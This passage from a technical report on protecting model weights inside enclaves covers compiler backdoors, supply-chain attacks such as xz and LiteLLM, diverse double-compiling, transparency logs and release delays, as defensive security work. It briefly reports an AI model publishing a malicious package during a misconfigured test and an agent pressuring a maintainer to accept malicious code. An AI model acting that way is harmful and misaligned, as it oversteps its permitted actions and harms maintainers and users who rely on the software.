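The hard part is making the second build independent. If one infrastructure team runs both the build server and the rebuild server, a dishonest administrator can put the same implant on both, and the measurements will match. The rebuilder should therefore use a separate account and machines that the build team can't access. They should also get the source directly from the repository, because the build team could have altered its own copy.

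An attestable build works better when one party holds several roles. Hugenroth and colleagues allow one party to run the repository, the build service and the servers under it, because the enclave still records the source it compiled. But they assume the verifier is honest. Inside one company, an employee maintains the list of accepted builder images. Anyone who can add an image to that list can approve a builder that inserts a leak, which gives them much the same power as a policy administrator.

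In Anthropic's 2025 research design, the build server also signs the programs that the loader will accept. Whoever controlled that server could alter a program after review and have it signed, as in the SGX experiment. If the server signed only programs whose measurement an independent rebuild had confirmed, its administrator would need the rebuilder's help to do this. This protection holds only if the administrator cannot switch off the confirmation step or use the signing key directly.

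The hypothetical laboratory could reasonably put an automatic gate in front of the key release policy. The gate would accept a new measurement only if the build record listed the approved commit and a separate team's rebuild gave the same result. A build administrator could then no longer insert a leak alone, but the four policy administrators still could if they controlled the gate or could edit the policy without going through it.

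An outside verifier would add independence that no internal team can fully provide. The laboratory could let an auditor rebuild the loader under a confidentiality agreement. It could also use the approach in *Attestable Audit* and show the auditor only hashes, but then somebody the auditor trusts must have read the source that matches those hashes. Wilde and colleagues found that customers rarely push for such checks. One developer who sells reproducibility as a feature told them that customers think it is very important, but settle for a ticked box once they learn what verification involves.

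## What if the compiler, a dependency or a build tool has been subverted?

An independent rebuild can expose a build administrator who tampers with one server. But if both servers use a compiler that contains malicious code, they will produce the same leaking program and the measurements will match. An attacker could also put the leaking code in an outside library, which even an uncompromised compiler would build into the enclave program.

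A laboratory can protect a small loader from altered tools by building those tools from two independent starting points and comparing the resulting binaries. Comparing binaries can't show whether a library's maintainers are honest, so the best protection against a subverted library is to use very few libraries.

### Thompson's compiler

The classic account of an altered compiler comes from Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts from the fact that the C compiler is itself a C program, so building a new version requires an older one. The attack has four steps:

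1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that watches for Unix's login program. Whenever the compiler builds that program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds more code that watches for the compiler's own source. Whenever the compiler builds a new compiler, it inserts both pieces of malicious code.
3. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
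4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but each new compiler still contains the backdoor because the previous one inserted it.

A compiler subverted to attack an enclave would target the loader instead of the login program, adding a few instructions that send out the 32-byte data key. An insider would need access to the compiler only once. The leak would reappear in every release, even if the laboratory later closed the insider's accounts.

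Thompson did build such a compiler, though it never left his own organisation. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a mistake made it one byte longer each time somebody recompiled it. Its users noticed and eventually broke its ability to copy itself, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

Most known attacks on developers' tools have been simpler. Wheeler describes XcodeGhost, a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools that came to light in 2015. The security company FireEye estimated that XcodeGhost had added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. In an operation disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in game developers' software so that it used a tampered library with a similar name. Both attacks did a great deal of damage without needing to copy themselves into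 later compilers.

### Why matching rebuilds can both be wrong

If T* is an altered toolchain, and the source S, libraries L and build environment E are all clean, the build team and the rebuilder both compute the measurement

m* = H(build(S, L, T*, E))

and their results agree. As Courtès (2022), in *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix*, puts it, such a process "just reproducibly builds a malicious binary". *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) gives the same warning about independent rebuilders.

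An attestable build has the same weakness. It accurately records the hash of T*, but this doesn't help if the laboratory has already approved that hash. If someone later discovers that T* is malicious, the laboratory can use the record to find every release that T* produced.

### One altered tool in NixOS

An attacker can subvert a build without altering the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on NixOS, a version of Linux that builds its packages from precise recipes. NixOS starts from a "bootstrap seed" of about twenty ready-made programs, including a compiler. It uses them to build new tools from source, then rebuilds some of those tools using the newly built ones. The final build environment no longer refers to the seed.

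The researchers altered one program in the seed, strip, which removes unneeded information from finished programs and never reads source code. They left all source code and recipes unchanged. The alteration passed from each copy of strip to the next, and from the last copy to the programs in the finished system. It was a harmless test that made those programs print a message when run.

They then built NixOS's graphical installer, and all 1,199 of its packages built successfully. Of the 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message, including programs written in C, Rust and Go. The exception was Firefox, because its build recipe doesn't run `strip`. The installer also passed all its functional tests.

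Malka and colleagues explain why the usual checks would not react:

- Reviewers would find nothing in the source, the recipes or the dependency records, because all of them are clean.
- A rebuild from the same seed would reproduce the altered programs exactly.
- A signed record of a build step would truthfully show that the step had run as planned.

They inferred this from the design and don't report testing each check. The reasoning is convincing when someone rebuilds from the same seed. A rebuild from a clean seed should produce different bytes and expose the alteration.

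The experiment covered one version of NixOS on one type of processor, and other Linux distributions may not use strip in the same way. The attacker also has to get an altered program into the seed. That is difficult for an outsider, but Malka and colleagues include an authorised update to the seed among the possible routes. At a laboratory, updating the base image for builds is somebody's ordinary job. A reviewer of that update may see only that one long hash has replaced another.

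Their prototype was deliberately easy to notice. A real attacker could leave almost every program alone and wait, possibly for years, until the build reached their target. Replacing strip with a trusted copy would not end the risk. The researchers examined nearly forty other tools and found one that could carry the same attack and two more that plausibly could.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

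Wheeler's answer to Thompson is diverse double-compiling, which is based on an idea from the programmer Henry Spencer. It uses a second, unrelated compiler to test whether a compiler's binary matches its source. In the simplest case, the compiler under test is a binary, A, built from source s using an earlier copy of the same compiler. T now stands for the second compiler alone, and X(s) for the binary that a compiler X produces from s.

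1. Compile s with A. If the result isn't identical to A, the build isn't repeatable and the test can't continue.
2. Compile s with the second compiler: B₁ = T(s).
3. Compile s again with the result: B₂ = B₁(s).
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ and A will normally have different bytes, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. Wheeler's method never compares the two, so this difference doesn't undermine it, though people often raise it as an objection. If A has not been subverted, A and B₁ are both faithful translations of s, so they must produce the same output from the same input. A produces A in step 1, so B₁ must also produce A in step 3.

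If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it passes step 1 because it copies the backdoor into its successor. B₁ has no backdoor, since T built it from clean source. B₂ therefore has none either, so it does not match A.

The second compiler only has to accept the language that s uses and be free of malicious code that affects this test. It can be slow, unsuitable for everyday work, or even malicious in some unrelated way. The defender can choose it after the attack, or write a new one, so an attacker can't easily prepare for it. The compiler under test must always give the same output for the same input.

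Wheeler supports the method with a formal proof and tests on four compilers. One was GCC, the standard compiler for much of Linux, and another was a small Lisp compiler that he deliberately corrupted. Because of the proof, an attacker can defeat the test only by making one of the proof's assumptions false. The most vulnerable assumption is that the two compilers are independent. When developers applied the method to GNU Mes, a small C compiler, they got identical results on three Linux distributions. Wheeler considers this only limited extra assurance, because all three used versions of GCC and shared other components.

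A compiler can pass the test and still be unsafe, because passing only means that people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source. If an insider has openly added a leak to that source, both routes will reproduce it.

Malka and colleagues say that diverse double-compiling would miss their altered `strip`, because the same copy would process both sides of the comparison. This is true if the tester replaces only the compiler. But Wheeler requires every program used in the test to be trustworthy, and a shared, altered `strip` breaks that condition. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a 2009 mailing-list exchange with Wheeler, Evron objected that the problem continues down the chain until people have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" can reasonably include many other components. The second build should therefore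 have its own linker, packaging tools and copy of `strip`.

The method is much harder to extend to hardware. Wheeler thinks this is possible in principle, but checking whether two chips are identical isn't easy, and chip designers often can't legally inspect the components they license.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

A developer can also avoid depending on a large set of precompiled programs. GNU Guix, a Linux distribution that builds everything from source, originally started its builds from about 250 megabytes of binaries, an amount its manual says is "next to impossible" to audit.

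GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a build that starts from a 357-byte program. The program reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes out the corresponding bytes, and an expert can check it by hand. The build uses it to make a slightly better tool, then uses that tool to make another. After several steps, the build reaches GNU Mes, then a small C compiler called TinyCC, then an old version of GCC, and finally a modern one.

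Besides the 357-byte binary, Guix in 2023 still relied on a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes to run the first build steps. The whole process also ran on an existing Linux kernel and supported only Intel-compatible processors.

Other languages need their own bootstraps. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) describes one for OCaml. Rust matters more here because it is a sensible language for a new loader. Each version of the Rust compiler needs the version before it, and most Linux distributions begin with a binary from the Rust project. Brousseau's *Reproducible builds made easy* describes how to avoid this by using mrustc, a separate compiler written in C++, to build Rust 1.54 from source. Rust 1.54 can then build 1.55, and so on up to the current version.

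Brousseau works for Turnkey, a company that runs its own software in enclaves. Turnkey and two other companies funded a Linux distribution called StageX for this purpose. StageX starts from a seed even smaller than Guix's, 190 bytes according to Brousseau and 181 according to the StageX documentation. At least two people sign each package, so one maintainer can't publish one alone. Turnkey also publishes QuorumOS, a small enclave operating system that it builds with StageX and packages for AWS enclaves. This is a vendor's account of its own work, but the code is public and shows that a developer can already build an enclave program this way.

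The approach doesn't cover NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA libraries, which a laboratory can't rebuild from any seed. That is another reason to decrypt the data key in a small, separate enclave that doesn't contain them.

A tiny seed also can't make the source trustworthy. Millions of lines of code separate the 357-byte seed from a modern GCC, and somebody still has to read them.

### A maintainer who waited years

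A malicious dependency already contains the attack, unlike clean source code that an altered tool corrupts. The clearest case is xz, a compression program and library found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to the project in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the original maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

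In February 2024, one of those releases contained a backdoor that, on some Linux systems, would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login server. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it five weeks later while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. Most stable Linux distributions had not yet adopted the release.

Malka and colleagues note that the malicious code was hidden in supporting files and activated by the scripts that built the release. One of those scripts was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so a rebuild from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor, while a build from the repository would have left it inactive. A laboratory should therefore build its dependencies from the repository, or at least explain every difference between it and the archive.

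Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. A laboratory that vets its 15 remaining insiders would not have vetted Jia Tan, but if its enclave image had contained the library, Jia Tan would have had power similar to theirs. Jia Tan earned trust through patience and useful work, as a dishonest employee could.

### Attacks through build services and AI software

Several attacks in 2025 and 2026 were much quicker because the attackers stole a maintainer's access instead of earning it. In March 2025, attackers took over tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that more than 23,000 projects used in their automated builds on GitHub. They moved its existing version labels to malicious code, which printed the projects' passwords and keys in their build logs. Later that year, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. According to Malka and colleagues, it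 stole maintainers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages.

The most relevant case for AI developers is LiteLLM, an open-source program that sends requests to many companies' models in one format. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported more than 95 million downloads a month. LiteLLM would normally run outside an enclave, but it often has access to valuable credentials, and engineers may install it on the same machines they use to build enclave software.

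The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy on 19 March and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM five days later. Trivy's maker had responded to an earlier breach by replacing its credentials over several days, and the attackers may have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. LiteLLM's build service ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a self-published account. The altered scanner could then steal the token that LiteLLM used to publish releases. The malicious code was in the published package but not in the public repository, so reading the repository would not have revealed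 it.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after that attack. On 21 October, attackers used the new process to publish another malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that they used one engineer's account to change the pipeline and start the release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third's to delete the records. The official pipeline signed the malicious version, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum.

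The attack was possible because the company had accidentally published a master key five months earlier, in May, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The company removed the file but never cancelled the key, and the attackers eventually used it to reach a token that controlled all the company's repositories. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version in roughly two hours.

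One piece of evidence survived in the build record for LiteLLM's container image, which Help Net Security reports listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm". An automatic check for the exact repository name would have rejected the image, even though the signature was genuine. A laboratory that collects build records should run this kind of check before every release.

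AI agents are now also a possible source of such attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious Python package during a misconfigured security test. Other reports from 2026 describe an agent pressuring a maintainer to accept malicious code.

### What an enclave team can do

Several inexpensive measures help, but each addresses a different attack.

| Measure | Altered tool in the starting set | Package swapped after approval | Malicious release by a trusted maintainer |
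|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every input by hash | No help | Stops it | Delays it until someone approves the release |
| Keep private copies of inputs | No help | Stops it | Delays it in the same way |
| Build the tools by two independent routes | Exposes it | No help | No help |
| Remove dependencies | Leaves fewer tools to alter | Leaves fewer packages to swap | Leaves fewer maintainers to trust |

A hash identifies an exact file, whereas the owner of a version number or a label such as "latest" may be able to point it at a different file. In the October attack on LiteLLM, people who had pinned an earlier version were safe, while those who installed the newest version got the malicious one. The team should also pin compilers, scanners and build add-ons by hash, since Trivy was one of these tools and not part of LiteLLM itself.

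Pinning hashes also protects against insecure downloads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that a vendor distributed its tools for building enclaves over an unencrypted web connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them in transit. Encrypting the connection prevents that, but it doesn't help if an attacker controls the vendor's server. Checking the download against a hash obtained by another route protects against both attacks.

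*StageX* (Grove and Vick, 2026) describes a practical build process that first downloads its listed inputs and then compiles with the network switched off, so a malicious build script can't fetch anything extra during compilation. If the laboratory also keeps private copies of the inputs, it can still rebuild an old release after the original files have disappeared. These copies can be tedious to maintain. Turnkey's first system required its engineers to archive and sign hundreds of Debian packages for every project, and the company abandoned it after a few months.

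Someone still has to decide when to accept a new version. The malicious LiteLLM release of October was available for less than three hours, so a team that always waited a week would have avoided it. The xz backdoor took about five weeks to discover, so a week would not have been enough. Long waits also delay security fixes. A reasonable compromise is to wait several weeks by default and allow an urgent fix sooner if two people have read every changed line.

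Building the enclave program with two different compilers and comparing the results won't work, because the binaries will differ anyway. The two routes have to end at the same tools:

1. One engineer builds the laboratory's chosen compiler, linker and packaging tools from a tiny seed.
2. A second engineer builds the same versions on a separate machine, starting from a different operating system's ready-made tools.
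3. Both engineers use the new tools to build those tools again, because the first results will differ.
4. They compare hashes. If every tool matches, each builds the enclave program and they compare its measurement.

An insider would then have to place the same implant in both starting sets. The laboratory needs to repeat steps 1 to 3 only when it changes its tools, which might be once or twice a year. The list of approved tool hashes needs the same protection as the key release policy, because anyone who can edit the list unnoticed can put an altered compiler back.

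Cutting dependencies is the only one of these measures that reduces how many outsiders the laboratory has to trust. Suppose each library independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a malicious release in any year. For a program with n libraries, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each library independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being subverted, the chance of at least one subverted library would be about 1.2 per cent for a loader with 12 libraries and 18 per cent for an engine with 200. Nobody knows the true rate, and attackers prefer some libraries to others, but the difference between the two programs is still large. To remove the risk from a library, developers have to delete it from the image, not just stop calling it. Two of the three malicious LiteLLM releases installed code that ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

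## Can a public log expose a malicious release or policy change?

The attackers who took over LiteLLM's release process used one engineer's account to delete the records of what they had done. A transparency log is an append-only record that lets other people detect deletions or alterations. If every enclave release and every edit to the key release policy had to be recorded in such a log, an insider could still make a malicious release or edit but could not hide it afterwards.

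For model weights, discovering a malicious release or policy change afterwards is often too late, because a program can leak the data key in less than a second. A log protects weights much better if the KMS refuses anything that isn't in the log and waits long enough for somebody to object to a new entry. Apple and Meta enforce the first condition to protect users' data. The large cloud providers' ordinary key services don't appear to enforce either condition when a customer edits a key release policy.

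### Eight entries and three hashes

Most transparency logs store their entries as the leaves of a Merkle tree, the structure that Kettle uses for build inputs. Take a log of eight entries, e₁ to e₈, each describing a release or a policy edit. The operator hashes every entry, so that h₁ = H(e₁) and so on, then combines the hashes in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈)

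h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

R₈ = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

The root, R₈, changes if any entry changes. The operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time together to produce a signed tree head.

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The verifier then rebuilds the path from the entry to the root:

1. Hash e₃ to get h₃.
2. Combine h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄.
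3. Combine h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₋₄.
4. Combine h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₈, and check that the operator has signed the result.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the log's tree, so doubling the log's length adds only one hash. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 640 bytes, which a KMS can check almost instantly.

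A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, R₆ = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₆). Once the log has eight entries, the operator supplies h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The auditor uses the first two to recompute R₆, then all three to compute R₈ = H(h₁₋₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)). If both match the signed roots, the first six entries are unchanged. An operator who had deleted or altered entry e₃ could not find hashes that give both roots.

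### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest operator can keep two logs, showing the KMS one that contains the malicious release and the auditors one that omits it. Each log is consistent with its own earlier entries, so neither the KMS nor the auditors will detect the discrepancy unless they compare tree heads.

Independent witnesses can do the comparing for them. A witness remembers the last tree head it signed, and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The KMS and the auditors then accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. If they require M signatures from N witnesses, two conflicting tree heads need 2M signatures between them, so the number of witnesses who must have signed both is at least

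2M − N

If a log needs signatures from four of five witnesses, an operator could get two conflicting logs signed only if at least three witnesses broke the rule by signing both. If it needs only two signatures, no witness would have to break the rule, because the operator could show one log to two honest witnesses and the other log to two different ones.

A witness doesn't need to see the log's entries, because a consistency proof consists only of hashes. A developer can therefore have outsiders check the log's consistency without letting them read it.

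Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, checks that each new edition of the log of WhatsApp users' public encryption keys follows the previous one in sequence and has a unique hash, then signs it. For Private Processing, the enclave service that summarises WhatsApp messages, Cloudflare keeps the log itself. Meta acknowledges in a footnote to the October 2026 revision of *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) that this is a simple log, not a Merkle tree. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare not to drop entries or show different versions to different people. The arrangement is still a useful barrier against Meta's own staff, who would need an accomplice at Cloudflare.

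Microsoft's signing transparency service, which logs releases of some of Microsoft's cloud software, relies on enclaves instead of an outside operator. Microsoft acknowledges two remaining risks. Someone who broke the enclave hardware could produce diverging logs. After a serious failure, a malicious operator could restart the service from an earlier point and lose the later entries. Microsoft advises users to keep their receipts, which contain inclusion proofs, and to check that a restarted log still includes the entries the receipts cover. A laboratory should keep its receipts where the log's operator can't delete them.

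### Refusing unlogged code

Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, a September 2024 post about protecting users' prompts, describes a KMS that makes the log part of the access check. The KMS releases a key to an enclave only if the enclave presents log receipts for its virtual machine image and for the policy on which containers it may run. Engineers can update the service at any time without anyone's approval, as long as they log the update first.

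Meta enforces its log in two places. The user's phone checks for Cloudflare's signature before it sends any messages, and the enclaves check for it before they connect to one another or load a model. Meta builds Cloudflare's public key into the phone's software. A KMS would need to protect the keys of its log and witnesses in a similar way, because an insider who could replace those keys could set up a false log and sign its tree heads.

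The alternative is to let the software run and read the log later. Microsoft describes its signing transparency service as "detection over prevention". Someone with a stolen signing key can still produce a valid signature, but the signature will appear in the log, where an auditor may notice it.

Neither design stops an insider who is willing to log the malicious release. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical laboratory logs a leaking program at six on a Friday evening. The KMS finds the entry and releases D to the program, which sends it out. An auditor who reads the entry on Monday learns which program ran and whose signature it carried, but D has already leaked.

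If the thief has D but hasn't yet copied the encrypted file, the laboratory may still be able to use that knowledge to save the weights, by encrypting them under a new key and destroying every copy that D can decrypt.

A log also deters people by recording who signed each release. This should work well on an employee who wants to keep their job and stay out of prison, but it will have much less effect on one who has already arranged to leave the country, or on an outsider using a stolen account.

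### Waiting before the key is released

A delay between logging and key release gives the auditor a chance to act first. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes such a delay for the company's enclave key service. The service reads its list of accepted measurements from a program on a public blockchain, where everyone can see each change. For production systems, Phala recommends that several people approve a change and that it take effect 24 to 72 hours after approval. Both safeguards are optional, and without them one administrator's change takes effect at once.

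A delay would be most useful against an administrator who adds a permission and removes it minutes later. With a 72-hour delay, the new permission would be in the log for three days before it took effect.

The laboratory would have to work out some details:

- A delay of 48 hours that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening. The laboratory should either count working days or pay somebody to watch the log at weekends.
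- The person watching needs the power to cancel a pending change, and shouldn't be one of the four policy administrators.
- The KMS needs a clock that insiders can't move forward. Meta's enclaves combine an authenticated time service with a counter in the processor that the host can't influence.
- Withdrawing a measurement should take effect immediately, because it can only reduce access. Phala's delay applies to withdrawals too, even in an emergency, so a program with a known flaw could go on receiving keys for up to three days.

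A delay also holds back urgent patches, which need some kind of exception that insiders can't exploit.

Software can do the routine monitoring by comparing each new log entry with the laboratory's list of approved releases and raising an alarm if there is no match. This is easy at the laboratory's rate of 26 releases a year. It would catch a program that someone had signed in secret, but not a leak in an approved release, which somebody can find only by examining the program.

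### What Apple, Meta, Google and Microsoft let outsiders see

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a service of the same name that processes requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. SecurityWeek reports that Apple's published source code includes Thimble, the component that enforces the public log on users' devices. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download each release's binaries and run them in a virtual machine. Apple encourages this scrutiny by paying between $50,000 and $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

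Apple has promised to publish every production image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if relevant updates are available, according to a commitment quoted in a post on ComputerBase. Apple may therefore use an image before publishing it, and until then an outsider may see a hash without being able to examine the program behind it. Meta also allows a delay, typically up to 90 days, for releases with security fixes that other companies have disclosed to it in confidence. Publishing within three months is reasonable for privacy research but would be too late to stop a theft of weights.

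Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the binaries, the lists of withdrawn releases and the identities of the machines allowed to take part. The log holds only hashes of the models and system prompts, which stay private. Listing the machines would help protect weights too, because it would reveal an insider who added their own server.

The Trail of Bits review shows that a log can be easy to get round. Hess and colleagues found that the WhatsApp service didn't enforce the log's namespaces, which label different kinds of entry, so a verifier could accept an entry logged for one purpose as permission for another. Log entries also never expired, and the hashes of private items didn't preserve their file structure, so two different arrangements of files could share a hash. Meta's current design checks both namespaces and expiry dates. The review also reported that outsiders couldn't reproduce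 the virtual machine images, so anyone looking for a leak would have had to study the binary.

Google has disclosed less about Private AI Compute, its service for running Gemini models on personal data. By the end of 2025 it had released a summary of an audit by NCC Group but no source code, so outsiders could not compare the running software with its source.

Microsoft's signing transparency service is generally available, but in 2026 it covers only four of Microsoft's own services: Azure Attestation, Managed HSM, the confidential ledger and the signing service itself. The 2024 KMS design has progressed more slowly. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) still listed confidential inference with Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription model, as a preview.

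From April to June 2025, the security company IOActive reviewed Microsoft's log. Its *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) reports one flaw with a security impact, a typo that stopped the software from fully validating attestation data. Microsoft fixed it. The result is encouraging, but the review did not cover the hardware, the production deployment or the initial set-up. IOActive warned that someone who set up the service with compromised code could later make malicious changes that looked properly logged. Insiders usually set up the service, so a developer should have someone from outside verify the set-up.

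Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, is easier for an ordinary developer to adopt. Its public log, Rekor, lists software signed through Sigstore, according to the anonymous engineering site sysdesign-wiki. A developer could watch Rekor for unexpected signatures. But when attackers control the official release process, as they did at LiteLLM, the log entry for a malicious program looks genuine.

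| System | What rejects unlogged code | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Every production image, sometimes up to 90 days late |
| Meta Private Processing | The user's phone and other enclaves | Binaries, for eligible researchers |
| Google Private AI Compute | Unclear from public documents | A summary of an audit |
| Microsoft confidential inference (preview) | The KMS | Logged images and policies; some source code stays private |
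| Microsoft signing transparency | Nothing by itself | Signing records for four Microsoft services |
| Sigstore | The user's software, if set to require an entry | Signing records; the program only if its developer publishes it |

### Why weights are harder to protect this way

In Apple's and Meta's systems, the user's device decides whether to send data. An employee can log a malicious release but can't easily change what millions of phones require. When a developer protects its own weights, however, a key management service (KMS) run by its own staff decides whether to release the decryption key. A policy administrator who can switch off the log-entry requirement can bypass the log.

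A malicious release that runs for an hour in a messaging service exposes the messages from that hour, but in a weight-protection system a single successful start can expose the whole model permanently. Apple and Meta also try to prevent an attacker from steering a particular user to a compromised machine, which limits how many people one bad server can harm. This gives weights almost no protection, because every server that runs the model holds the same weights.

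The tree, the witnesses and the receipts would work for weights without modification, but the developer has to add a delay and prevent its own administrators from changing the requirement for a log entry.

### Logging the key release policy

An entry about a policy change has to contain enough for somebody else to judge it. Microsoft's entries for software releases are a reasonable starting point, with build information, measurements, the signer's identity and a timestamp. For a key release policy, an entry should contain:

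- the key's identifier and the complete policy before and after the change;
- every other setting that could lead to the key, such as grants and permitted operations, and any change to who may edit them;
- the source commit and build record behind each new measurement;
- the names and signatures of the people who proposed and approved the change;
- the time when the change takes effect.

A log that recorded only the policy itself would miss an AWS grant.

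A KMS could refuse an unlogged change as follows, with P′ for the proposed policy:

1. The administrator signs P′ and submits it to the log.
2. The log returns an inclusion proof and a tree head that the witnesses have signed.
3. After the delay, the administrator sends P′, the proof and the current tree head to the KMS.
4. The KMS checks the proof and the signatures. It also checks that the log extends the last version it saw, that the delay has passed and that nobody has cancelled the change.
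5. If every check succeeds, the KMS adopts P′.

The KMS has to run in an enclave, or on hardware that its administrators can't reprogram, because otherwise they could remove step 4. Updates to the KMS program need the same log and delay.

Among the large cloud providers, Microsoft's 2024 design comes closest to a public log of policy changes. Its administrators can change key release policies, but Microsoft said that all such changes "will be recorded in a transparency ledger" and that outside auditors would be able to get a copy of the full history. The plan covered Microsoft's own inference service, where the keys protect users' prompts. Microsoft's signing transparency service logs the code of Managed HSM, which holds customers' keys, but Microsoft doesn't mention logging the policies that customers attach to those keys.

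AWS records policy edits in CloudTrail, but AWS KMS applies them without requiring anyone outside the account to see the record first. An administrator with broad enough rights can also switch off the trail that saves those records to the developer's storage. As far as public documentation shows, the ordinary key services of AWS, Microsoft and Google all give customers this kind of audit log.

Phala's service puts the accepted measurements on a public record and reads them from there. A developer could also build a KMS on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, the open-source software that Microsoft's signing log runs on. Microsoft says the framework supports governance by proposals and votes. Either way, the developer takes on the work and the risks of running its own KMS.

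A laboratory that stays with AWS can still copy every CloudTrail record about its keys to a log that outsiders witness. It should add an entry every hour, even when nothing has changed, so that a gap shows somebody has stopped the copying. This would detect a malicious edit but not prevent it. However, it is cheap and the laboratory could set it up in weeks.

### Keeping the code secret

A frontier developer may not want to publish its serving code, which can reveal how its models work and how it runs them cheaply. Microsoft has had this problem with some OpenAI models, which use proprietary inference code. Its fallback is to publish the sandbox around the code and show that the sandbox limits the code's access to the network and disk. For protecting weights, this works best if a separate loader keeps the decryption key from the inference code.

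A developer can log hashes and keep everything else private. The hashes would let auditors prove later which program ran, and would prevent anyone from secretly replacing an old release. But an outsider can't tell whether a hash belongs to a harmless program. A hash of something short, such as a policy with a few settings, may also reveal its contents, because an outsider can hash every likely version and compare the results. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this. The timing of entries can also reveal, for example, that a new model is about to launch, unless only the witnesses see the tree heads.

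To guard against insiders, the log must be outside the control of the people whose actions it records, but it doesn't have to be public. The laboratory could keep full entries in a private log, have three or more outside organisations witness the tree heads, and let a closed group of auditors read everything. Under a confidentiality agreement, those auditors could inspect the loader's source, rebuild it and compare the measurement with the log. At 5,000 lines, the loader is small enough for them to read each change within a delay of two or three days.

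In closed auditing, the developer chooses and pays the auditors, so they may be reluctant to hold up a release. They would also know the code well enough to help a thief, though they wouldn't need access to any key. Even so, two outside auditors who can cancel a release would protect the weights better than a public list of hashes that nobody can interpret.

### Auditing code inside an enclave

*Attestable Audit*, a proposal from October 2026, would let a verifier learn the result of an audit without trusting the developer or reading the source. It adds a second record to the attestable build. With h for the hash of the source, m₁ for the measurement of the finished program and m₂ for the measurement of the program now running:

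1. An enclave builds the program, and the hardware signs a record that links h to m₁.
2. Another enclave runs automated checks on the same source. These can include security scanners, an AI reviewer or a program that checks mathematical proofs. The hardware signs a record that links h to the checks and their results.
3. The running enclave attests to m₂.
4. The verifier confirms that both records contain the same h and the same hash of the build settings, and that m₂ equals m₁.

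The verifier then knows that the running program was built from the source code that produced those results. The software in the auditing and building enclaves must be open to inspection, but the developer's code stays private. The developer could put both records in a transparency log, and a KMS could require them before releasing a key.

So far there is only a small prototype. It runs a syntax check and the Bandit security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave. The prototype produces a valid signed record, but it doesn't test the full chain from source to running program. Bandit looks for common security mistakes, so a tool like it would probably miss a deliberate leak.

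A developer can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones. *Attestable Audit* therefore recommends that the verifier decide in advance which checks it requires. A malicious author can still test versions of a leak in private until one passes. The proposal makes that easier, because it publishes a reviewing model's instructions so that the verifier knows what the result means.

The method is better suited to checks that an author can't get round by trial and error. If the laboratory proved that D affects only the decryption of the weights, an enclave could check the proof without revealing the loader's code. The method also works on files other than source code, so an enclave could check a proposed key release policy and certify that every permission requires an approved measurement. A policy is short, and a program can check that rule completely. The check would reject the permission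 the administrator added in the AWS example, so nobody would have to spot it in a log.

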